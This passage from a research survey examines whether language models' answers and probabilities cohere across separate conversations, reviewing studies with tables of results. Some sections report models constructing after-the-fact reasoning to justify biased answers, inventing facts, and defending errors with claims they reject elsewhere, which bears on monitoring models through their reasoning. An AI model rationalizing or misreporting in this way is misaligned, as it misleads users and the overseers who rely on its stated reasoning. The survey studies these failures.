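where the sum runs over the options. A model that moves from always choosing A to always choosing B scores 0. One that moves from 90% A and 10% B to 60% A and 40% B scores 1 − ½(0.09 + 0.09) = 0.91. For open-ended answers, a measure of similarity between two answers takes the place of an exact match.

C3 measures how far the added sentences shift a model's answers and ignores how much the answers varied to begin with, so a model that chooses A and B equally often, with or without the added sentences, gets a perfect score of 1. C3 also pools the answers from all the added sentences, so if half of them push the model toward A and half toward B, the effects can cancel out.

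To see how often correct answers score higher than incorrect ones (a measure called the AUROC, where chance gives 0.5), Wu and colleagues counted a question as correct if the model got it right in at least half of its samples. They compared C3 with two simpler scores: agreement among repeated answers to the unchanged prompt, which is the signal behind majority voting, and agreement among answers to paraphrases. The figures are averages over 16 models:

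| Test | C3 | Repeated answers | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic word problems | 0.917 | 0.861 | 0.841 |
| Short biographies | 0.873 | 0.858 | 0.828 |
| Programming | 0.847 | 0.812 | 0.778 |
| Short factual questions | 0.823 | 0.792 | 0.773 |
| Common sense | 0.722 | 0.643 | 0.634 |
| High-school statistics | 0.597 | 0.577 | 0.547 |

C3 did best on all six tests, but it beat plain repetition by only 0.015 to 0.079, so asking the same question again provided most of the same information about correctness. Paraphrasing did worse than repetition on every test, which Wu and colleagues attribute partly to the paraphrasing models, which can change the meaning. Asking a model to state its own confidence performed close to chance, with an AUROC between 0.490 and 0.542.

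The added text did not have to be carefully written. On the short factual questions, C3 reached 0.833 with sentences from Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, and 0.801 with random text from the web. Wu and colleagues also tried a simpler score, the average agreement between answers with and without the added text, which reached 0.813. This score gives the undecided model 0.5 instead of 1, so it includes noise as well as shift. Since it did about as well, separating noise from shift may matter little for spotting wrong answers, though it matters a lot for deciding whether a model's credences are coherent.

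The average on high-school statistics was low, but models differed widely. C3 reached 0.793 for Llama 3.1 405B and 0.753 for GPT-4.1, but was no better than guessing for Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 nano. Wu and colleagues also found a cluster of statistics questions that the models got wrong whatever text came first, and suggest that the models share a misconception there.

Wu and colleagues ran ten more models on this test only, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across all 26 models, C3 rose with release date, and they conclude that newer models are becoming more credible. The trend suggests that irrelevant text affects newer models less, but it comes from a single subject, the one in which steadiness predicted correctness least well.

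### Asking for related probabilities

To find out whether a model's credences in a claim and its negation sum to 1, the tester has to ask about both. Repeating, rewording or padding one question is not enough. Related questions can check both kinds of coherence that Hofweber and colleagues distinguish, logical and probabilistic.

The simplest probabilistic check is whether a model's probabilities for a claim and its negation sum to 100%, but this check misses some errors. Suppose the correct probability of rain is 30%, made up of 20% for rain with wind and 10% for rain without wind, and a model moves every probability a fifth of the way toward 50%. It gives 34% for rain and 66% for no rain, which sum to 100%, so it passes the check. But it gives 26% for rain with wind and 18% for rain without wind, which sum to 44% instead of the 34% it gave for rain.

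Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested models with equations that coherent probabilities must satisfy. The models often violated them, in systematic ways that resemble human errors. When the models were asked for the same judgment repeatedly, their answers varied most when the average probability was in the middle of the range and less toward either end, as people's do. Zhu and Griffiths draw a parallel with the Bayesian Sampler, a theory in which a person estimates a probability from a few mental examples and a prior expectation. The prior pulls extreme estimates toward the middle. On this account, some incoherence is a predictable result of how the judgment is formed, and averaging over more answers would not remove it.

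Newer evidence comes from *Latent Coherence* (2026), which covers seven frontier models and the law of total probability. The law links the probability of an event to its probability under each of several conditions:

P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B)

If a model gives a 30% chance of snow, an 80% chance that a train is late if it snows and a 20% chance if it does not, it should put the chance of a late train at 0.24 + 0.14 = 38%. In *Latent Coherence*, the degree of coherence varied about 4.5-fold between the models. Persistent incoherence was specific to particular items and had nothing to do with how long the model reasoned. It was also a sign that the model's probabilities were wrong. Sampling noise would not keep returning to the same items, so these results point to conflicts between the credences themselves. (For a measure that turns such conflicts into a guaranteed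 betting profit, see "Checking a model with separate queries".)

### Case files: many questions about the same facts

Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026) study logical coherence across a larger set of questions in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*. They wrote 390 "case files", each a short list of facts and rules about something like a meeting schedule or a set of access permissions. Each case file came with groups of about five related questions. For every question, the model had to say whether the case file entails a statement, contradicts it or leaves it unknown.

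In the basic version, the model answered each question separately at temperature 0, seeing the case file but none of its other answers. A solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical statements can all be true at once, then checked the case file and the answers together. An answer of "unknown" adds nothing to the set, so it cannot cause a conflict.

DeepSeek-R1, released in 2025, answered 80% of the questions correctly, but its answers could all be true together in only 56% of the sets. Four other open models had similar results, with 74 to 79% of answers correct and 46 to 55% of sets consistent. Salla and colleagues conclude that many of the failures are contradictions between answers rather than isolated mistakes.

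Their measure does not establish this. A model that gets each answer right 80% of the time, with independent errors, will get all five right only 33% of the time, so a rate of 56% suggests that many sets with a mistake still passed. One wrong answer can also be enough to fail a set, because the solver checks the answers together with the case file. If the case file contradicts a statement and the model answers that it follows, the set is unsatisfiable whatever the other answers are. The 44% of sets that failed must include some ordinary reasoning errors of this kind, in an unknown proportion.

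Majority voting helped only a little. When Salla and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each question and took the most common one, DeepSeek-R1 got 86% of the questions right, but only 63% of its sets of answers were satisfiable. Voting happens separately for each question, so it doesn't ensure that the winning answers are consistent with each other.

Their own method repairs the answers one at a time:

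1. The model turns its answer into a logical statement, which joins the case file and the statements from earlier answers.
2. The solver checks whether everything can still be true. If so, the answer stands.
3. If not, the solver picks out a group of statements that already conflict with the case file.
4. The model sees the case file, the current question and the conflicting statements, and proposes a revision. It can change the current answer or withdraw earlier ones, but the method prefers to leave earlier answers alone.
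5. The solver accepts the revision only if it removes the conflict. After two failed attempts, the current answer becomes "unknown".

In one of their examples, a model's first answer is that two meetings can overlap. Its later answer is that every overlap respects the room's capacity, but this one would exceed it. The solver detects the conflict, and the model changes its first answer to "unknown".

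With repair, 94% of DeepSeek-R1's sets were satisfiable and 85% of its answers were correct. Repair took 1.55 times as long as the basic version, compared with 2.75 times for majority voting. Salla and colleagues report that the share of "unknown" answers barely changed, so the model did not reach 94% by giving more of them. A separate comparison in their paper gives different starting figures for DeepSeek-R1, with 68% of answers correct and 62% of sets satisfiable, and they do not explain the difference. Both comparisons show a large improvement, but the exact figures are less certain.

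The 94% also doesn't measure across-context coherence, because the model no longer answers from a fresh context during repair. It sees the earlier statements that its new answer conflicts with, and the solver rejects anything that does not fit. Repair doesn't change the weights, so if the model answered the questions separately again, its score would presumably return to 56%. Repair still left 15% of the answers wrong, and since only 6% of the sets failed, most of the wrong answers must be in sets that passed. Salla and colleagues also describe a version in which the model simply sees all its earlier answers. Results for this version would have allowed a direct comparison between the two forms of coherence, but they report none.

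### Comparing beliefs with bets

A related question can also ask for a decision. If a model thinks an event has a 60% chance and can bet on it at a price that implies 45%, it should bet that the event will happen. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested seven models this way on 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. They asked for the model's credence in one prompt. In another, they gave the crowd's forecast as a market price and asked the model to bet in line with its own beliefs. Another variation, an experiment with integer sequences, appears in "How each form changes as models become more capable".

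At most 79% of any model's bets were on the side its credence favored, and for the GPT models the share was often below half. Each model mostly chose the same side when Pal and colleagues changed the goal from maximizing expected money to a more cautious one, so the bets were not random. An inability to work out bets does not fully explain the mismatch either, because six of the seven models always chose the right side when offered a bet on a fair coin at the wrong price, and GPT-4o and the two Gemini models also got the amount exactly right.

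Only the betting prompt showed the market price, which is evidence about the event, so a sensible forecaster might well move their credence toward it. But moving part of the way does not change which side to bet on. Someone at 60% who sees a price of 45% and settles at 52.5% should still bet on the event. The price can therefore explain a smaller bet more easily than a bet on the wrong side. When the credence starts close to the price, though, a little noise is enough to reverse the bet.

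The prompt may also have affected the results. The example that Pal and colleagues print includes one worked calculation, which ends in a bet on "yes", and a model that copied it would bet consistently regardless of its credence. Pal and colleagues acknowledge that some of the inconsistency may come from poor methods of extracting a model's confidence.

Smolin and Wilder obtained more favorable results with newer models. For the most capable ones, stated probabilities predicted well how the models' decisions would rank the cases, and the decisions predicted well how the stated probabilities would rank them. But ranking is an easier test than betting at a given price. A model that acted as if every probability were ten points higher than it reported would still rank the cases in the same order, but it would bet on the wrong side whenever the price fell between the reported probability and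 the one it acted on.

Pal and colleagues also tested whether models revise their credences correctly. They gave a model part of a patient's medical record, asked how likely diabetes was, then supplied the rest and asked again. They compared the second answer with the one probability theory required, given the model's own estimates of how likely the new measurements were with and without diabetes. Even for the best model, the gap was about 24 percentage points. However, both questions came in the same conversation, so the result does not cleanly measure across-context coherence.

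### Repeated tasks and different tasks

*Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (Banerjee and Raichura, 2026) uses similar vocabulary for a different comparison. It studies 9,191 attempts by six AI agents to fix software problems, and distinguishes "within-task" consistency, between repeated attempts at one problem, from "cross-task" consistency, over an agent's attempts at many problems. Every attempt is a separate run without access to the others, so both measures compare fresh contexts. Repeating a problem changes only the random sample, while moving to another problem changes the task, usually to one with no logical connection to the first.

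Banerjee and Raichura summarized each attempt by 12 features, such as its length, how often it hit errors and how much of it was spent editing files. They trained a program to predict success from these features and worked out how much each feature contributed to each prediction. They then compared attempts by their patterns of contributions, where a score of 1 means the patterns match. An agent built on Llama 405B scored 0.348 within tasks and 0.071 across them, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.807 and 0.833. Banerjee and Raichura conclude that an agent can repeat itself on one problem without having a stable strategy for others.

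The size of the gap between agents depends heavily on the method. When Banerjee and Raichura put the 12 features on a common scale and compared them directly, all six agents scored between 0.28 and 0.54 across tasks, and the commercial models no longer scored higher than the others. All the Llama agents ran inside the same supporting software, which may partly explain why they resembled one another and differed from the rest.

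The 12 features describe how an attempt unfolded, not what the agent asserted, so the scores do not show whether the agent contradicted itself. An agent could score high by working in exactly the same way on two attempts at the same bug, yet blame a different line of code each time. A low cross-task score may only reflect that two unrelated bugs call for different approaches.

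## How agreement inside a conversation hides contradictions between conversations

A model can agree with itself in almost every conversation and still contradict itself when the same questions come in separate conversations. The argument for this has two premises and a conclusion:

1. In a conversation, a model's later answers depend on its earlier ones.
2. This dependence makes the answers agree more, whatever credences the model has in fresh contexts.
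3. A high score for agreement within conversations therefore puts no lower limit on agreement between conversations.

Experiments can test the premises, and a short calculation shows how the conclusion follows.

### Swapping the order of two questions

The 60/60 model from the previous section answers yes to a claim 60% of the time and yes to its negation 60% of the time in fresh contexts. If a user asks both questions in one conversation, and the second answer is consistent with the first 98% of the time, only 2% of these conversations contain a contradiction.

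Which side the model takes now depends on which question comes first. The model says yes to the first question in 60% of conversations, so it endorses the claim in 60% of conversations that start with the claim but only about 40% of those that start with its negation. This can't be seen in a single transcript, so a tester has to run conversations in both orders and compare them.

The table adds two other models, one with coherent credences and one that says yes to everything when asked in fresh contexts:

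| Yes to the claim / yes to the negation, fresh contexts | Clashes between fresh contexts | Contradictions within a conversation | Claim endorsed when it comes first | Claim endorsed when the negation comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 48% | 2% | 60% | 60% |
| 60% / 60% | 52% | 2% | 60% | 40% |
| 100% / 100% | 100% | 2% | 100% | 2% |

All three get the same score within a conversation. If the second answer is consistent with the first with probability m, the rate of contradictions is 1 − m, regardless of the model's credences. A model can therefore score almost perfectly within a conversation and still contradict itself between fresh contexts at the highest possible rate.

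The order swap does pick up the credences. Let p be the probability of a yes to the claim in a fresh context and q the probability of a yes to the negation. Going by first answers alone, the model endorses the claim with probability p in one order and 1 − q in the other. The gap is

p − (1 − q) = p + q − 1

which is exactly how far the credences exceed 1. This is no coincidence, because the first answer in any conversation comes from a context that contains none of the model's other answers. Swapping the order is a way of running a fresh-context test. It finds no fault with the 60/40 model, although two users who each ask that model about the claim will get opposite answers 48% of the time. Those disagreements are sampling noise.

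### Whether later answers follow earlier ones

There is good evidence that later answers depend on earlier ones. Kumaran and colleagues found that hiding a model's first answer made the model much more likely to change it. In their personality test, Sandhan and colleagues varied how many of the most recent questions and answers they kept in GPT-3.5-Turbo's context. The more they kept, the closer its ratings came to those it gave with the whole conversation in context.

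*Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) looks at questions that came up more than once in 100 conversations with Llama 3.1. A noticeable share got different kinds of answers in different conversations. This generally happened more often in conversations that stayed on one topic, where we might have expected more similar answers.

The model's own replies can also affect its final answer. *Same Evidence, Different Answers* (2026) compares a task given in a single prompt with the same task given piece by piece, with the model replying after each piece. The user supplies the same information in both versions, so the probabilities of the final answers should be nearly the same. But in the piece-by-piece version, the context still contains the model's early replies, written before it had all the facts. If those replies pull the final answer away from the evidence, the probabilities will differ between the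 two versions.

This dependence tends to raise agreement, but not always. In the personality test, DeepSeek-R1 gave less repeatable ratings when it could see its earlier ones, and other models often agreed with both of two conflicting statements. These exceptions weaken the argument only slightly, because its conclusion requires only that a model with incoherent credences can score well within conversations, and a model that usually follows its first answer can do that.

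Sandhan and colleagues also ran a kind of order swap, giving models the 120 statements in a random order, grouped by personality trait, or rotating through the five traits. The two GPT models showed about the same personality in each order. The profiles of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B changed, most of all when the statements were grouped by trait. Yet with the order fixed and the temperature at 0, both of these models gave every statement the same rating in all three runs, so repeating the questionnaire in the same order would not have revealed the inconsistency.

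In a further test, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo played 32 fictional characters, from *Harry Potter* and other works, whose personalities people had already rated. GPT-3.5-Turbo was much more consistent when it could see its earlier answers, giving identical ratings in all three runs to 51% of the questions, up from 35%. It was only slightly more accurate, with its average distance from the human ratings falling from 6.94 to 6.45, compared with 8.21 for random answers. GPT-4-Turbo's results were similar.

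*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) had already objected to giving a model a whole questionnaire in one transcript, because the answers are then not independent. Twenty answers that agree may provide little more evidence than the first few.

### Reversed questions in separate contexts

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) measured contradictions between contexts by asking 15 models pairs of opposite questions. For example, they asked whether Lota in Chile has a larger area than Buffalo, New York, and separately whether Buffalo has a larger area than Lota. One answer should be yes and the other no. The 4,834 pairs covered properties such as the length of books, the release dates of films and the positions of places. The researchers chose fairly obscure subjects to make the questions hard, and used ChatGPT-4o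 to filter out ambiguous questions. Each model answered every question ten times, reasoning step by step before it said yes or no.

They flagged a pair if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points. In practice, at least 15 of the 20 answers were the same word.
- Over all questions of that type, such as which of two books is shorter, the model's answers leaned toward yes or toward no by at least five percentage points.
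- The question with the lower accuracy was the one whose correct answer went against this lean.

This test is strict because it requires p + q, in the notation above, to be at least 1.5 or at most 0.5. The 60/60 model, whose sum is 1.2, would meet the accuracy condition only by luck, on about one pair in eight. A low rate of flagged pairs therefore does not rule out milder incoherence.

The table gives the results for the eight models with the highest rates, along with two patterns that a separate judge model found in the reasoning. A single pair can show both patterns.

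| Model | Flagged pairs | Of these, facts changed | Of these, argument switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% | 51% | 78% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% | 67% | 45% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% | 76% | 28% |
| Qwen 32B | 4.50% | 99% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% | 36% | 76% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.09% | 88% | 41% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% | 14% | 8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.23% | 68% | 22% |

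The other seven were all below 0.5%, including DeepSeek R1 at 0.37% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.14%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short allowance for extended thinking was lowest, at 0.04%, or two pairs. This was partly because it often declined to answer, and a refusal can't contradict another response. On 27% of the questions, at least one of its ten responses reached no clear yes or no. With a much longer allowance, that share fell to 6.5% and the share of flagged pairs rose to 0.25%. Arcuschin and colleagues found that the longer reasoning sometimes ended in made-up grounds for an answer.

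Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the clearest example of a switched argument. The Ajay River is in India, at about 23° north, and the Salar de Arizaro is a salt flat in Argentina, at about 24° south. When asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, the model compared the hemispheres and correctly answered no in 198 of 200 responses. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it answered no in 126 of 200, many of them on the grounds that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents. The rates of yes answers to the two questions therefore add up to at most 38%, when they should add up to 100%.

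Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking changed a fact instead. In 25 out of 25 responses, it said that the film *Taal* came out later than *Puratchikkaaran*, and in 23 out of another 25, it said that *Puratchikkaaran* came out later than *Taal*. It always dated *Taal* correctly to 1999 and moved the other film before or after 1999 to fit its answer. When the researchers asked directly for the release date of *Puratchikkaaran*, the model said it had no specific information when extended thinking was off, and gave dates from 1987 to 2013 when it was on. About a third of its reasoning texts on the original questions acknowledged some doubt about the dates, but none of its final answers did.

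In each of these responses the reasoning supports the answer, so a reader would notice the contradiction only by comparing the two. Arcuschin and colleagues did not ask both questions in a single conversation, so they did not measure how much of the contradiction would have disappeared in that setting.

Sampling noise explains some of the flagged pairs. A model that guessed at random would give the same word at least 15 times out of 20 on about 4% of pairs, but it should rarely meet the other two conditions because it wouldn't lean toward yes or no. To check, Arcuschin and colleagues collected 100 responses per question for the flagged pairs of the eight models with the lowest rates. On average, 76% of the pairs still qualified.

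Ambiguity is harder to exclude. One of the researchers checked 300 pairs that had passed the filter and judged about 2% of them ambiguous. Nine of the 15 models had rates below 2%, so ambiguous questions could account for many of their flagged pairs, but they could not account for GPT-4o-mini's 13.49%. Its rate was still 9.06% on a new set of places chosen so that only latitude or only longitude differed much, and 12.81% when the prompt allowed "N/A" as an answer. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro had no flagged pairs on the new places.

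Arcuschin and colleagues think that the models lean toward yes or no on certain types of question and then construct reasoning to justify the answer. They call this implicit post-hoc rationalization. Such a lean would produce a 60/60 model, since it pushes the answers to both questions the same way.

They also consider a rival explanation, that a question's wording affects which facts the model recalls, so it reasons honestly each time but from different facts. They reply that, across the eight models with at least 30 flagged pairs, a median of 18% of those pairs had a switched argument with no change in the facts. They also trained a simple program to read Llama 3.3 70B's internal activity before it began to reason. The program predicted about two-thirds of the variation between question types in how often the model would say yes.

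This evidence is suggestive but not decisive. In a median of 52% of flagged pairs, only the facts changed, as the recall explanation predicts. Predicting an answer from internal activity also doesn't establish that the activity caused it, and Arcuschin and colleagues say they have not settled the direction of causation. The dispute matters greatly to anyone who hopes to monitor a model by reading its reasoning, but it matters less for coherence, because on either account the model gives contradictory answers in separate contexts and defends each one fluently.

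### Defending an answer with claims the model rejects elsewhere

Pressure to stay consistent within a conversation can create contradictions between conversations as well as hide them. When asked whether 9,677 is prime, GPT-4 wrongly said no and explained that 13 × 745 = 9,677. (The product is 9,685.) In a new session, GPT-4 correctly said that 13 does not divide 9,677. The false claim was consistent with the answer the model had already given, and the model rejected the claim when that answer was not in the context.

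In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 questions. The models had to say whether a number was prime in the first set, whether any US senator from a given state had attended a given college in the second, and whether a list of flights connected two cities in the third. Both models nearly always began with "yes" or "no", before working anything out. On average, ChatGPT was wrong 60% of the time and GPT-4 83%, and every wrong answer came with a justification.

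The researchers then took the false claim out of each justification and asked about it in a new session. Averaged over the three sets, ChatGPT recognized 67.37% of its false claims as false and GPT-4 recognized 87.03%. ChatGPT's rate ranged from 37% for prime numbers to 97% for flights. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models had the relevant knowledge but stayed consistent with an earlier mistake. They ran the models at temperature 0, and higher temperatures changed the results little.

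The recognition rates may be somewhat too high. Zhang and colleagues tested recognition with questions such as whether 13 divides 9,677 or whether a certain flight exists, and the correct answer was always no. A model biased toward answering no would reject many false claims even if it knew little. They did not ask a matching set of questions whose correct answer was yes, which would have shown how large this effect was.

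In these 2023 experiments, the simplest remedy was to tell the models to think step by step. This cut the error rates to 9% for ChatGPT and 4% for GPT-4, because the models no longer committed to an answer in the first word. Current reasoning models think step by step by default. The section "How each form changes as models become more capable" covers how the effect varies with model size.

Writing out the reasoning first does not entirely prevent the problem. Arcuschin and colleagues found related cases on problems from the Putnam, a difficult university mathematics competition. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, had to find every positive whole number n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. It tried one set of values for n = 2, which failed, and then wrote that careful examination had ruled out every n from 2 upward. In a new chat, the same model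 judged this step an obviously invalid deduction. The final answer, n = 1, was correct, so checking only the answer would not have revealed the gap in the proof.

### Coherent values on request

Agreement within one context can also be misleading when a model answers a questionnaire about values. Psychologists have found that people's values form a rough circle. For example, people who care a lot about independent thinking tend to care about excitement too, which is next to it on the circle, and less about conformity, which is on the far side. A model's ratings could follow this pattern in one context even if the model doesn't have a settled set of values.

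*Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2024) gave six models a questionnaire that measures 19 values with three questions each. Each question describes a person, such as one who thinks it is important to take care of those close to them, and asks how similar that person is to the respondent. The models saw all 57 descriptions at once and rated them in a single context. With no other instructions, a model either gave nearly the same ratings on every run or gave inconsistent ratings to questions about the same value.

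The results changed when the prompt told the model to answer as a person with one particular value, such as "protecting the natural environment from destruction or pollution". Rozen and colleagues mapped how ratings of the 19 values varied together across runs and measured the map's distance from the human one, where 0 is a perfect match. The distance fell from 0.92 to 0.23 for GPT-4, from 0.87 to 0.11 for Gemini Pro and from 0.61 to 0.10 for Llama 3.1 70B. The models rated the value named in the prompt and its neighbors on the circle high, and values on the opposite side low. The prompt mentioned only one value, so the models filled in the rest of the profile themselves.

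Showing the models all the questions in advance was not essential. When Rozen and colleagues asked the two Llama models one question at a time, with a value in the prompt, the distance was 0.18 for the smaller model, the same as before, and 0.14 for the larger one.

The improvement over the bare questionnaire is probably smaller than it looks. To map which values go together, the researchers needed ratings that varied between runs, and without a value in the prompt some models' ratings hardly varied. A poor match can therefore result from too little variation rather than from conflicting values. Nor does a model contradict itself when its profile changes from one prompt to another, because it was told to answer as a different person. The finding does show that a model can work out a whole coherent profile from one sentence, so the coherence of such a profile is not evidence that the values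 are a stable feature of the weights.

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) tests whether a model rates related questions similarly because it has the trait they measure or because it recognizes that they belong together. The researchers compared ordinary questionnaire ratings with profiles based on the probabilities with which the models generate text. In the probability-based profiles, questions about the same trait varied almost as much as questions grouped at random. This suggests that the similar ratings come at least partly from the models recognizing related questions.

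Other experiments compare a model's profile between conversations. *Stick to your Role!* (2024) had models play fictional characters or real people, hold conversations on different topics and then answer questions about values. It tested whether characters who ranked high on a value after one topic still ranked high after another. Every model's rankings were less stable than those of real people, even though the comparison favored the models. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

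### What separate conversations have in common

According to the masking argument, agreement within conversations is poor evidence about agreement between them, which may still be high. Models are sometimes more consistent between conversations than within one. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), models played patients and filled in a standard eating disorder questionnaire. For five of six models, scores from separate conversations typically varied by only 2 to 4% of their average, and 30% of the items got exactly the same score in all 50 runs. But over a neutral conversation of nine exchanges, the scores of four out of five models rose gradually.

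Stable scores like these may be largely due to the prompt, which gave the model the same patient description every time. *PICon* (2026) tested systems that play characters by asking each one some basic questions, resetting the conversation, and repeating the questions. Agreement between the sessions ranged from 0.31 for a system called Consistent LLM to 0.92 for one called DeepPersona. When the researchers repeated the test with the questions shuffled and the random choice of words removed, Consistent LLM scored 0.15 and DeepPersona 0.95. Sampling noise therefore doesn't explain Consistent LLM's low score, although the new order of questions may have contributed to it.

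Smolin and Wilder provide the strongest evidence that models are substantially coherent across contexts. They sent each model 16 separate prompts about each case, and the model reasoned afresh for each one, so it could not make its answers agree by copying earlier ones. A single number per case still predicted the most capable models' answers well.

Some prompts described the same decision in different terms. One told the model to screen a patient for kidney disease if the chance of disease was at least 33.3%. Another said that missing a case was twice as bad as screening someone healthy, and a third offered a bet that would gain two points if the patient had the disease and lose one if not. Someone who wanted the best average result would use the same cutoff in all three. Weaker models used different cutoffs for different versions, and often needed a higher probability to accept a bet. GPT-5.6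 Terra, the strongest model tested this way, stayed close to the correct cutoff in each version.

Smolin and Wilder then tested whether a belief carries over from one line of reasoning to another. For 30 cases in each field, they had a model reason about the case 20 separate times and answer all 16 prompts after each. They inferred a belief from some of the answers after one piece of reasoning and used it to predict answers after another. The predictions usually kept some of their accuracy, but they were generally better when both sets of answers followed the same reasoning, sometimes much better.

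Instances of one model thus tend to have similar but not identical beliefs. The shared weights explain only part of the similarity, because every context also contained the same description of the patient or the game. A different model given that description might also predict some of the answers. Smolin and Wilder ran this experiment on only two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, and neither was among the most capable in their study, so the beliefs of stronger models may carry over better between contexts.

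In a separate experiment, Smolin and Wilder traced about half of the variance in the stated probabilities for a case to differences between pieces of reasoning. This gives a rough idea of how much variation a single conversation can hide. Suppose a model's probabilities for one patient have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across many fresh contexts. A tester who keeps one piece of reasoning in the context and repeatedly asks for the probability would remove half the variance and see a standard deviation of only about 7 points. The answers would also cluster around whatever figure that reasoning led to, and repeating the question would not show how far that figure was from the model's average.

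## How each form changes as models become more capable

As models improve, a conversation could hide less inconsistency or more of it. If models give consistent answers in every fresh context, there is less inconsistency to hide. But a better model is also better at continuing text, including its own, so it may follow its first answer more closely. Both could happen at once. Studies of these trends also differ in how they compare capability. Some compare larger models with smaller ones, some compare newer models with older ones, and some give the same model more time to reason.

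### Number sequences with more than one right answer

Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity*, gave OpenAI models number sequences that fit more than one rule. For example, 7, 11, 15 continues with 19 if the rule is to add 4, but with 15 under a less familiar rule that combines the binary digits of two numbers. They asked for the next number in one context and for the rule, written as a short piece of code, in another. Each prompt listed the possible types of rule. The two answers counted as consistent if the rule produced both the numbers in the question and the model's own next number.

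| Model | Consistent | Expected from random choices | Correct rule | Correct next number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 66.9% | 8.5% | 31.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 74.7% | 10.0% | 50.3% | 77.6% |
| GPT-4 | 82.2% | 15.2% | 59.1% | 78.6% |

The last two columns come from sequences with only one right answer. The random figures are what a model of the same accuracy would score if it picked among valid answers at random. They rise because a model that finds more valid rules will match its own next number more often by luck. Consistency rose by 15 points from the first model to the last, but its lead over the random figure rose by only 9, from 58 to 67. Better arithmetic may therefore account for part of the improvement. A model that can't find any rule that fits the numbers also fails the test, even if it has no conflict between two valid rules. When Bartsch and colleagues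 made the task harder by writing the numbers in binary, consistency still closely followed the ability to find a correct rule.

The models ran at temperature 0, so a slight preference for adding 4 would have been enough to produce 19 every time. For text-davinci-003, the only model whose probabilities they could read, Bartsch and colleagues found that the other right continuations nearly always ranked above every wrong one. With ordinary sampling, the model would sometimes have given one of those instead. The models also misjudged their own consistency. When shown their own rule and number, the two older models judged them consistent too often, while GPT-4, the most consistent of the three, did so far too rarely.

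These models date from 2023 or earlier, but later comparisons mostly show the same trend. C3 scores rose with release date in Wu and colleagues' study, and GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself far more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro on Arcuschin and colleagues' reversed questions.

### Updating on evidence

Bayes' theorem says how much a piece of evidence should change a probability. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested whether larger models follow it more closely. One of their examples is a conversation about literature in which the speaker is about to name a favourite author. In separate contexts they read three things from the model's output probabilities:

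- how likely the speaker is to name Jane Austen or William Shakespeare (the prior);
- how likely the speaker is to mention a preference for "social observers" after naming each author (the likelihood);
- how likely the speaker is to name each author after mentioning that preference (the posterior).

The theorem connects them:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose the model starts with odds of 1 to 2 on Austen against Shakespeare, and finds the remark four times as likely from someone who has named Austen. The odds should become 2 to 1. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the change in the log odds should equal the log of the likelihood ratio. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the two:

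BCC = Corr(log likelihood ratio, log posterior odds − log prior odds)

A score of 0 means that changes in the model's beliefs have no linear relation to the changes its own likelihoods imply, and 1 means that the two are perfectly correlated. Across 6,460 combinations of options, evidence and conversation, the score ranged from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2, with 0.14 billion weights, to 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with about 15 billion. It rose with size in all five model families, with one exception among the GPT-2 models. Models with higher scores also tended to do better on common tests of ability.

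However, a correlation does not measure the size of the steps. In the example, a model that moved only to even odds would have gone half the required distance on the log scale, and a model that always went half the distance would still have a correlation of 1. The real models moved about 30 to 50% as far as they should have. Even the Qwen model moved in the wrong direction about a quarter of the time. Imran and colleagues note that Fluri and colleagues, who measured the size of the errors, found no improvement in this kind of coherence between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although other kinds improved. They suspect that a measure based on errors penalizes models for making more confident predictions.

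All of these models had only been pretrained, and Hofweber and colleagues think such models have no beliefs and no duty to be coherent. The models might become more coherent anyway, because the probabilities in this test are about what a writer will say next, and real frequencies of text obey Bayes' theorem even if the writers contradict one another. A model that matched those frequencies perfectly would score close to 1, so the rising scores may only reflect better text prediction. The largest model tested is also small by current standards.

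### Preferences and value ladders

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) found that larger models have more consistent preferences, even though questions of preference have no correct answer for a better model to find. When models chose between pairs of outcomes, the larger models' choices fitted a single scale of value better and contained fewer cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

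In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) object that it is easy to fit a scale to a fixed set of choices, and argue that a real preference should extend to new options. They took 100 outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and made each the middle rung of a seven-rung "value ladder". For example, if the middle rung is that a human is happy for ten minutes, the bottom one is a faint flicker of contentment and the top one is the most intense happiness of that person's life.

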